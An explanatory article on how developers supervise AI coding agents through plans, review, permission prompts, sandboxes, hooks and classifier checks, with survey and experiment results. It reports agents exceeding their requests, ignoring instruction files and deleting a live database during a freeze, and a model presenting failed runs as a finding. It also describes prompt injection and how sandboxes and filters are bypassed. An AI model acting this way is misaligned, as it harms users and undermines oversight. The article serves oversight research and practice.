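# How people supervise AI coding agents: review, security checks and skills

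## What a coding agent does and where a person can check it

An AI coding agent is a program that carries out a software task in many steps, using a large language model to choose each one. The user describes what the software should do. The agent then reads the existing files, changes them, runs commands and tests, and continues until the model marks the work as finished. Popular examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agent in GitHub Copilot. Earlier AI tools for programmers mostly completed the line a programmer was typing, so the programmer saw every suggestion before it went into a file. An agent can change twenty files and run fifty commands between two messages from its user. The user's remaining work is mostly supervision, which means directing the agent, watching it, checking its work and correcting it.

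### One task from request to release

The language model inside an agent only takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program around it does everything else. That program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools (read a file, edit a file, run a command). The model replies with a call to one of the tools. The program executes the call, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a closing message instead of a tool call, or until the user stops it. Everything the agent does to a computer passes through the program, so tool makers can build checks there.

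Suppose a clinic's booking system emails reminders at 9 a.m. clinic time, so patients who live abroad get theirs in the middle of the night. A developer asks an agent to fix it.

1. The developer writes the request. The wording is already a form of control: "send reminders at 9 a.m. in the patient's own time zone, and leave billing alone" gives the agent much less to guess than "fix the reminders".
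2. The agent reads the repository, the store that holds the project's files and the history of changes to them. It searches for "reminder" and opens what it finds. The developer can see which files it opens, and can interrupt if it is looking in the wrong place.
3. The agent writes a plan: record a time zone for each patient, convert the sending time, add a test. Many tools have a mode in which the agent changes nothing until the user accepts the plan. Rejecting a plan at this point is cheap, because no code depends on it yet.
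4. The agent edits the files. The tool displays each edit as a diff, the line-by-line record of what a change adds and removes. The developer can accept or refuse edits one at a time, or let them pile up and read them together at the end.
5. The agent runs commands to find out whether its edits work. Before a command runs, the tool may show a permission prompt, a message asking the user to approve the action. (Prompts have weaknesses of their own, since people who see a lot of them read them less closely.) The user can switch to auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking each time. The user can also confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses its commands can reach.
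6. One of those commands runs the test suite, a collection of small programs that exercise parts of the software and compare the results with the expected ones. A failed test sends the agent back to editing. The developer can read the tests as well as the code, and has reason to, because the agent may have written or altered them itself.
7. The agent saves its work as a commit, an entry in the repository's history, and submits a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. The developer can read the complete diff before it goes out to anyone else.
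8. Continuous integration, a service that builds the software afresh and runs the tests on every proposed change, reports whether the change passes. Then comes code review, in which someone (or something) other than the author examines the change and approves it, rejects it or asks for corrections.
9. The team releases the new version to the clinic. It can start with a few patients, watch for errors and go back to the old version if reminders go wrong.

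People don't have to check the agent's work at all of these points. One developer may type a single-sentence request, auto-approve every command and accept the result without reading it, while another may stop the agent at each edit. Most supervision falls between these extremes, and how people divide their attention among the stages of a task affects which problems they catch.

### The code and the actions

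By the end of the task, the agent has written code and taken actions, and the two need different kinds of checking. The code's diff stays in the pull request, where a second person can read it the next day, and the clinic's reminders do not change until the team releases the new version.

An agent's actions take effect immediately. In step 5, for example, the agent might test its fix by running the reminder script against the live patient database, emailing 400 people about appointments they don't have. Or it might open a settings file to see how the system sends mail, and in doing so send the password in that file to the company that hosts the model. In either case, the diff would show only a few changed lines about time zones, so a reviewer could correctly approve the code without knowing what else the agent had done. Agents generally keep a log of the commands they ran, but a pull request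 does not normally include it.

For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues built a survey around this distinction. In August and September 2026, they surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Their examples of invisible effects are a command that deletes data and a file read that exposes secrets. They found that developers who review code carefully often approve actions without a close look, so careful code review is weak evidence of careful action approval. They recruited through LinkedIn posts, referrals and the paid-survey platform Prolific, and aimed for a range of practices rather than a representative sample.

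Preventing harm while an agent works and preventing harm from the code it writes require different checks. A sandbox can keep the agent away from the live database, but a faulty line written inside the sandbox will still run outside it after the release. Reading the diff can reveal the faulty line, but it doesn't stop the agent from damaging the database while it works. The agent may also take actions unrelated to the user's request, because a web page or bug report it reads may contain hidden instructions meant to steer it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

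### What code review was for

Programmers reviewed each other's changes long before coding agents existed. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, and sorted hundreds of review comments by subject. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but only a minority of comments were about defects, and there were more suggestions for tidying code that already worked. Much of the benefit was shared knowledge, as reviewers learned parts of the system they had not written and teams kept track of what was changing. Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change.

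An agent interferes with the second purpose more than the first. When a colleague writes a change, at least one person understands it before the review starts, and the reviewer can ask them about it. When an agent writes it, the developer who made the request knows what the code is supposed to do but not necessarily how it does it. If the reviewer then skims the change, it goes into the product without anyone on the team having learned it. The reviewer can ask the agent for an explanation, but someone has to check that against the code.

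### Bainbridge's argument about monitoring

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with industrial plants and aircraft in mind. Designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as slow and unreliable, but they leave that operator the tasks they could not automate. In practice, this means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

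Bainbridge argued that this leftover job is harder than it looks. People are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and even a well-motivated observer cannot keep it up for much more than half an hour. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who takes over after months of watching is less skilled just when the plant is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual. Operators also learn the process by running it, so the first operators of an automated plant rely on experience that their successors will never get. And if the company bought the machine because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions by repeating them and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable.

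Bainbridge's account of the control room only partly fits code review. A diff doesn't change while someone reads it, so a reviewer can run the code or come back to it in the morning, which an operator facing a runaway reactor cannot do. The account fits approving actions in the middle of a task much better, because the requests arrive one after another, most of them are harmless, and the developer may be busy with something else. The point about fading skill applies to both, since a developer who has stopped writing code still needs to know what good code looks like.

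### How many developers use agents

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives the clearest before-and-after comparison of agent use. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of respondents used AI agents at work, and in a smaller follow-up in late April 2026, 59% did. Two larger surveys have come out since. JetBrains, which sells programming tools including agents, published *AI Coding Agents* (2026), and Stack Overflow published highlights of its next annual survey in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

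| Data from | Who answered | Use of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Stack Overflow, annual survey | 31% at any frequency, 14% daily |
| Late April 2026 | Stack Overflow, 1,100 developers and other working professionals | 59% at any frequency, 37% daily |
| May–July 2026 | JetBrains, over 15,000 professional developers | 90% at least weekly, 68% daily |
| 2026 (published October) | Stack Overflow, annual survey, over 30,000 people | 66% of those who use AI |

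These figures can't be read as a single trend. In April, 50% of Stack Overflow's respondents used agents at least weekly, compared with 90% in the JetBrains survey only weeks later. Limiting the Stack Overflow figure to developers doesn't close the gap, because only 59% of full-stack developers, the largest group, used agents at all. Some of the difference is probably real growth, since JetBrains found that the share of professional developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% in May–July.

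But the two companies also reach different people. JetBrains sets quotas by region and reweights its answers, partly to correct for familiarity with its own products. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow's annual surveys rely on volunteers, whom the site finds mainly through its own pages, blog and email list. In the April follow-up, 21% of respondents used no AI at all, up from 14% in 2025, which suggests that the two groups differed in more than when they were surveyed.

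The October figure of 66% is the newest and the hardest to interpret. Stack Overflow gives it as a share of AI users and elsewhere puts "coding assistants/agents" in a single category, so it may include people who only use autocomplete. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by the software consultancy Ardan Labs, reports that 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool at work. If the 66% is a share of that group, it equals about 55% of all respondents. A cautious reading of these figures is that by mid-2026 more than half of the developers who answer such surveys were using agents, and most of those users did so daily.

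Most developers surveyed say they limit what agents can do on their own. In April, 63% of Stack Overflow's respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they blocked agents from making system changes without approval. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in familiar areas, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, so the last step in the clinic example mostly stays with people. In the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, while 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

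### Why capable models still need checking

Models now reach top scores on new benchmarks within months, so a developer might reasonably ask what a tired human reviewer adds. The research group Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving models pieces of its own staff's work to do and grading the results by hand, against the standard it applies to employees.

The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The November round included newer models, but *How good are Fable 5.2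 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of the six models met the employee standard. Two of the six held the top places in Epoch's ranking of AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Most automatic checks would have missed one mistake from the October round. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A test suite detects code that breaks, but this code ran. Catching the error took someone who would question the set-up after seeing so many blank answers.

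Epoch's scores are not error rates for coding agents, because the tasks come from a research group's work and much of that work is not software. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the comparison because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the same happens in software, the need for checking will shrink first in tasks where a person can describe a correct result exactly in advance. The clinic's time-zone fix is closer to that kind of task than most are.

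## Supervising one task, from plan to correction

Engineers described how people supervise automated machines decades before coding agents existed. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called this supervisory control. A computer handles the moment-to-moment control of an aircraft, a power plant or a robot, while a person gives it general directions and reads its reports. Sheridan's account is useful for coding agents because it treats supervision as a cycle, in which a careless early step makes more work later.

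### Sheridan's five stages

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, set out the cycle in five steps:

1. Plan: decide what the computer should control and when it should stop.
2. Teach: turn the plan into commands the computer can execute.
3. Monitor: watch it work and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break into the automatic control, to take over by hand or start a different task.
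5. Learn: work out from experience how to plan better next time.

They called the second step "instruct". The word "teach" comes from Sheridan's *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984).

The steps form loops of different lengths. A pilot adjusts an autopilot's heading within seconds, without leaving the monitoring step. If a storm closes the route, the pilot intervenes and goes back to step 2 to enter a new route. What the pilot learns may change the plan for another flight days later.

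### Seven stages for coding agents

In *The Work Behind Delegation* (September 2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues asked how much of this cycle still applies when the machine is a coding agent. They watched 19 developers, all with at least three years of experience, use their normal tools on a task from their own projects. The tasks ranged from adding tests to a web service to fixing order bugs in a trading system. Each developer worked for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers drafted a set of stages after eight sessions and checked it against each of the other 11, dropping one stage and adding one loop.

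| Stage | What the developer does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the test of success, and revises them until satisfied | Monitor or wait |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and edits as they appear | Review, or a new plan if something is badly wrong |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Monitor or review |
| Review | Checks the finished work by reading diffs, running tests and trying the feature | Teach, manual fix or the next task |
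| Teach | Prompts the agent again with what it got wrong | Monitor or wait, then review |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code by hand | Review |
| Update assets (optional) | Records a lesson in files that later tasks will use | The next plan |

The largest change is in teaching. Sheridan's operator had to translate a plan into something a machine could execute, such as a course or a temperature setting. A coding agent takes the plan in ordinary language, so writing the plan is already the first round of teaching. One participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching". Park and colleagues therefore use "teach" only for the corrections that follow a review.

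Skipping the translation saves work but removes a check. Someone who has to enter a number into a control panel notices when the plan doesn't contain one. A language model can fill the gap with a guess and carry on, and one participant said such guesses become visible only during review.

Waiting is new because agents can run for a long time without help. Some participants used the time to plan another task, and one sometimes watched YouTube. Participants also treated reviewing finished work as separate from watching the agent, whereas Sheridan put both under monitoring. Sheridan's last step, learning, took place in the supervisor's head, but developers now write some of what they learn into files that the agent can also use.

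The researchers showed participants Sheridan's five stages before asking for the diagrams, which may have led them to divide the work similarly. A 40-minute task allows only a few rounds of correction, so the study is better evidence for which stages exist than for how long each takes.

### What developers correct

For the second part of their study, Park and colleagues collected 41,757 Reddit posts from between 17 May and 17 August 2026, in two forums for users of Claude Code and Codex and a third for experienced developers. They used a language model to find passages about supervision, then analysed the 102 threads with the most such passages, which held 12,912 comments. Three demands came up at several stages of the work.

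The first was keeping the agent within what the developer intended. Agents changed the success criteria partway through, made assumptions nobody had approved or added features nobody had asked for. One developer counted any unplanned addition as a problem, "even if the extra thing looks reasonable on its own". Long sessions made this worse because an agent could build each fix on its own earlier assumptions.

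Developers also had to expect more of the code than "it works". They complained of repetitive and overly defensive code that passed its tests, and looked for duplicated or unused code during review. Third, they had to understand software they had not written. Some read the code while the agent worked, and one periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent "just to keep the map in my head".

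The threads show what these demands look like but not how common they are, because the researchers chose the threads that discussed supervision most. The survey by Wu and colleagues supplies some numbers. They asked developers why they step in while an agent is working:

- 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction.
- 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach.
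- 51% said it had changed more than they requested.
- 35% said it was about to modify files it should not touch.
- 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

These percentages are shares of developers, not of incidents, and developers could not step in over commands they didn't notice. Even so, the order matches the finding from the Reddit threads that most correction is about what the developer meant. The same developers wanted agents to stop and ask in similar situations. Of those who had stepped in over a misunderstood task, 66% wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others.

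Sometimes taking the work back takes less effort than correcting the agent. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% did so when guiding the agent would take more effort than the task. Sheridan and Hennessy had similarly noticed that, past a certain point, operators who distrust an automatic system prefer to do the job by hand and are more efficient that way. Wu and colleagues also found that 51% of respondents worked without an agent because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

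### A written plan for the clinic's fix

Many of the Reddit developers responded to these problems by putting more effort into the plan. One said a good plan let agents run "for days without interruption", and another said a tight enough plan needed no second round. Some had the agent interview them until it had no more questions, or asked two models to draft plans and criticise each other's. They also split the work into smaller pieces than they would have when coding by hand.

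Park and colleagues did not measure whether planning reduces later correction, and they list it as a question for future research. Planning has not replaced review. The first 30 threads they coded contained 366 passages about review and 204 about planning.

The plans that developers described had several parts in common, which the clinic's reminder fix can illustrate. Suppose the clinic is in London and some of its patients live in Los Angeles, where a 9 a.m. London email arrives at 1 a.m. A plan could read:

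- Goal: send each reminder at 9 a.m. in the patient's own time zone. If a patient has no time zone on record, use the clinic's.
- Approach: store the name of the time zone, and convert the time when scheduling each email.
- Non-goals: do not change billing, the wording of the emails or the booking pages. Do not add a new date library.
- Permitted files: the reminder scheduler, the patient record, the reminder tests and one new script that adds a time-zone column to the database.
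- Done when: for a patient in Los Angeles, the scheduler chooses 17:00 London time on 20 January 2027 and 16:00 on 17 March 2027, all existing tests pass, and the diff touches no other files.

The second date is there to catch code that always adds eight hours, which is a likely mistake. London is eight hours ahead of Los Angeles in January but only seven in mid-March, because American clocks go forward two weeks before British ones. Such code would pass the January test but fail the March one. The developer should write both tests, or at least read them, before the agent starts, and check afterwards that the agent has not changed them.

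Each part of the plan addresses a common reason for stepping in. The goal and the two dates leave less room for misunderstanding, the approach rules out an elaborate alternative, and the non-goals and file list make an unrequested change easy to recognise. A short script can compare the diff with the list of permitted files. But the plan is only text that the model reads, so it can't stop the agent from running the reminder script against the live patient database.

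### Replacing a correction with a file or a hook

A plan covers one task, and developers have to repeat some corrections in the next. Suppose the clinic's software stores every time in UTC, the international reference time, but the agent calls a function that returns the server's local time. The developer corrects the agent on Monday and has to correct it again on Wednesday. *ZORO* (2026), a paper about a tool that enforces project rules, describes developers repeating corrections session after session.

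Developers usually avoid repeating a correction by adding it to an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the tool loads at the start of each session. For example, a developer might add the line "Use UTC for all stored times". This works only if the agent follows the file.

Agents often don't follow the instructions in these files. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected instruction files and the commits that agents made under them, then used scripts to check 2,053 instructions against the code. Average compliance was 59.8%. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the rest some of the time. The split may be partly due to instructions that applied to a single commit, which could only score 0% or 100%. The scripts also can't tell whether an agent complied because of the file or would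 have written the same code without it. Still, it makes sense to check a new instruction against the next few commits, because an agent that ignores it at first may well keep ignoring it.

Longer instruction files are not obviously better. Voria and colleagues summarise an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files written by developers slightly raised the share of tasks that agents completed, files written by a language model slightly lowered it, and costs rose by about 20%. According to *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026), Gloaguen and colleagues recommended including only what the agent needs for its tasks. But the files tend to grow. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study of 1,867 repositories in which the average file more than tripled in length over its lifetime and developers were less likely to delete older instructions.

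A hook is more dependable for a rule that a script can check. It is a command that the tool itself runs at a fixed point, such as before every edit, whether or not the model judges it relevant. The developer could write a hook that searches each proposed edit for the local-time function, blocks any edit that contains it, and returns the message "use UTC" so the agent can try again. One Reddit developer concluded that having to repeat an instruction is "not a prompting problem, that's a missing hook". Another used a hook to run the most relevant test after each edit, so that mistakes showed up before the agent built on them.

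Software can also convert written rules into automatic checks. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites each instruction as an unambiguous statement and then generates a small program to test it. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* reports that compliance rose from 67.0% to 88.3% with these checks.

Hooks have gaps too. Anthropic's Claude Code guide, *Automate actions with hooks*, includes a script that stops the agent's editing tools from changing protected files, such as the one that holds passwords. The guide warns that the agent can still change those files with ordinary shell commands, and recommends a sandbox to limit what commands can write to. A simple script also can't judge whether a design is too complicated, so those corrections still depend on the instruction file and the reviewer.

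### How much control professionals keep

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) examined how experienced developers worked with agents between August and October 2025. They observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each and analysed 99 survey responses. All participants had at least three years of professional experience. The survey went to people active in AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so its respondents probably liked agents more than most developers did.

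They still controlled the design. All 11 observed developers who were building new features wrote the plan themselves, revised the agent's draft or had the agent polish their own. Nine of the 13 reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working outside their specialities, did not necessarily read the code but closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour.

The observed developers also handed over little work at once, with a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two of them had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. By contrast, the Reddit developer's agents ran for days in 2026, although that developer may be unusual.

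Huang and colleagues also counted how many survey respondents described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents. Most of those counted considered agents suitable for small, simple tasks (33 to 1) and for following a well-defined plan (28 to 2). The table shows some of the other counts alongside evidence from 2026. "High autonomy" means that a developer in Wu and colleagues' survey gave agents a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of independence for that activity.

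| Task | Suitable : unsuitable, August–October 2025 (Huang and colleagues) | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 19 : 2 | 53% give high autonomy (Wu and colleagues) |
| Documentation | 20 : 0 | 51% give high autonomy (Wu and colleagues) |
| High-level planning and design | 13 : 23 | 34% give high autonomy in planning (Wu and colleagues) |
| Security-critical code | 2 : 5 | 39% give high autonomy in security and compliance (Wu and colleagues) |
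| Business logic and specialist knowledge | 2 : 15 | One developer had an agent fix order bugs in a trading system (Park and colleagues) |
| Fast-running code | 3 : 9 | One developer had agents improve a program's loading time (Park and colleagues) |

The two columns measure different things, since a developer can find an agent suitable for a task and still watch it closely. Testing and documentation still rank at the top, and planning and security at the bottom. But the idea that some work is unsuitable for agents has weakened. A third or more of Wu and colleagues' respondents now let agents work largely on their own in areas that most of the respondents who mentioned them to Huang and colleagues considered unsuitable. The two single cases show only that developers now try such work with agents, not that the results were good. Huang and colleagues expected their list to become outdated because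 agents were already improving, but they thought production software would still require human supervision.

The kind of task is a poor guide to how closely a developer supervises an agent. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Most of the rest came from individual developers' ratings varying from one activity to another, factors the survey did not cover, and measurement error. A team that wants close supervision of its security work therefore has to agree on it, because two colleagues with the same task may give their agents very different amounts of freedom.

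## Approving what the agent does: prompts, automatic checks and sandboxes

How freely an agent can act depends on who or what approves its actions. The user can decide on each action, write rules in advance, have a second AI model decide, or allow every action. A sandbox can be used with any of these.

| Control | What it stops | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt: the user decides on each action | Any action the user recognises as harmful | Constant interruptions, and attention that fades as prompts accumulate |
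| Allow-rules: listed commands run, and the tool asks about the rest | Unlisted commands, until the user approves them | Rules match a command's wording, and a harmless-looking command can do harm |
| Sandbox: the operating system blocks access outside a boundary | Harm outside the boundary, however the agent words the command | Set-up work and blocked legitimate tasks, while everything inside the boundary stays exposed |
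| Classifier: a separate model judges each action | Many destructive or unrequested actions | Some misses, some false alarms and a little extra computing |
| No check | Nothing | No interruptions, but no protection either |

### How the controls work and where they leak

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 52 reports, a filter misjudged a command because it checked only the command's text. For example, a rule that blocks the delete command doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file. The reports show how controls fail but not how often, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

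Sandboxes avoid this problem by restricting files and network addresses instead of wording. But in 41 of the reports, the sandbox didn't suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites or builds, and the tool then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox, so users learned to accept or to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also has to cover whatever needs protecting. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the folder where the agent started and its subfolders. That would protect the rest of the clinic developer's laptop from changes, but not the live patient database, which is on another machine. Protecting the database also requires limiting network access or keeping the database password out of the project folder.

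Anthropic calls its classifier for Claude Code "auto mode". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit the project without a check, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

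Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It justified the change with evidence that people were doing little with the approval prompts.

### What people do with permission prompts

In August–September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they had approved seven types of agent action without close review during the past month or their most recent typical month. The researchers discarded 380 other submissions, most of them because the respondent finished too quickly.

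Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one of the seven types of action without a close look. The figure was 61% among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be chance. By type of action, the share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%). However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types, including destructive commands, without a close look.

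Developers who knew about the risks tended to check agents' actions less closely. Of the 147 who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported none. The odds of doing so were about three times as high in the first group (odds ratio 3.02). The ratio was still 2.76 after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have led people both to hear about more incidents and to approve more actions. A single survey can't show which came first, but the result suggests that a team shouldn't rely on stories about incidents to make people read prompts.

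Only 20% of respondents logged or audited agent actions, so most had no routine for finding a bad approval afterwards. These figures are self-reported, and it can be sensible to approve a familiar, harmless command without studying it. Some developers may also watch the agent instead of reading its approval prompts. Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often, but they also interrupt more often.

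For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Reading more closely would not always help. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run a set-up script, which shows the user the script's name but not the code it will run.

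Anthropic's usage data show people removing the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules covered Python or another language that can do almost anything, so they allowed far more than their wording suggests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

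### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

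The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, and subtraction gives the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the number blocked from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). People caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, which suggests that the two tend to miss the same commands.

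People also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to ordinary work. Anthropic, which sells the classifier, ran the comparison. The testers had no project or data of their own to lose, and a developer may well react differently to a command aimed at their own database. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

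Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People can do much better when they have fewer decisions to make and understand what each one means. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these. Those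 who first wrote standing rules blocked about 40%, mainly because they set most rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. An unrequested action isn't necessarily dangerous, so the 59.6% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. Some of this gap is expected, because most commands are harmless and rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for changes. But a plan also arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes in ordinary language what the agent will do. Developers mostly step in when the agent has misunderstood what they want, which is much easier to notice in a plan than in a line of shell code.

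### A year of 25,000 prompts

A developer who answers 100 prompts a day for 250 working days answers 25,000 a year. Suppose that five of them are dangerous, a number assumed here to illustrate what the experiment's detection rates would mean over a year.

| Who checks | Detection rate | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Person, average | 13.6% | 0.68 | 4.32 |
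| Person, early in a session | 17% | 0.85 | 4.15 |
| Classifier | 89% | 4.45 | 0.55 |
| Classifier and person | 89.6% | 4.48 | 0.52 |

A person who rejects 3% of prompts would turn down 750 in the year and still approve about four of the five dangerous ones. Most of the rejections would be for other reasons, such as the agent going about the task in the wrong way.

The classifier does far better, but it could still miss a harmful action during the year. If its misses are independent, there is a 44% chance that at least one of the five gets past it, and a team of 20 such developers should expect about 11 misses a year. Anthropic also found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on its employees' own work. At that rate, it would block about 100 of the 25,000. When this happens, the agent usually retries without interrupting the developer.

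### What an automatic check misses

The 89% applies to commands that were clearly dangerous. Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent did more than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the risk but treated a vague request as permission. For instance, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

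Vague requests caused many more misses in an independent test from November 2026. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. One instruction was to delete old experiment files, but it didn't specify whose. Of the actions that went beyond the user's intent as defined in the test, Claude Code's checker approved 54%, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%.

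For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the limit, so a careful person with the same information would also have had to guess. When the researchers added a sentence stating what the agent could change, the checkers approved only 8–26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence in the request, they never proposed an action outside the limit in 384 runs. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. The list of permitted files in the clinic developer's plan therefore helps the classifier as well as the agent, though real users won't always state their limits as completely as the researchers did.

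Clear limits don't help when a command's text doesn't show what it will do. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete anything. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs the command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the sandbox's state, runs the command with the network off, and gives a second model a short report of what changed. If that model rejects the changes, Caper restores the saved state.

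The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked the agent to run secretly damaged a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks under Claude Code's auto mode and in 6.9% when Caper replaced the built-in classifier. Caper wrongly blocked 2% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers designed most of these tasks to expose this weakness. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rate of harm fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

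### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service that builds software with an AI agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

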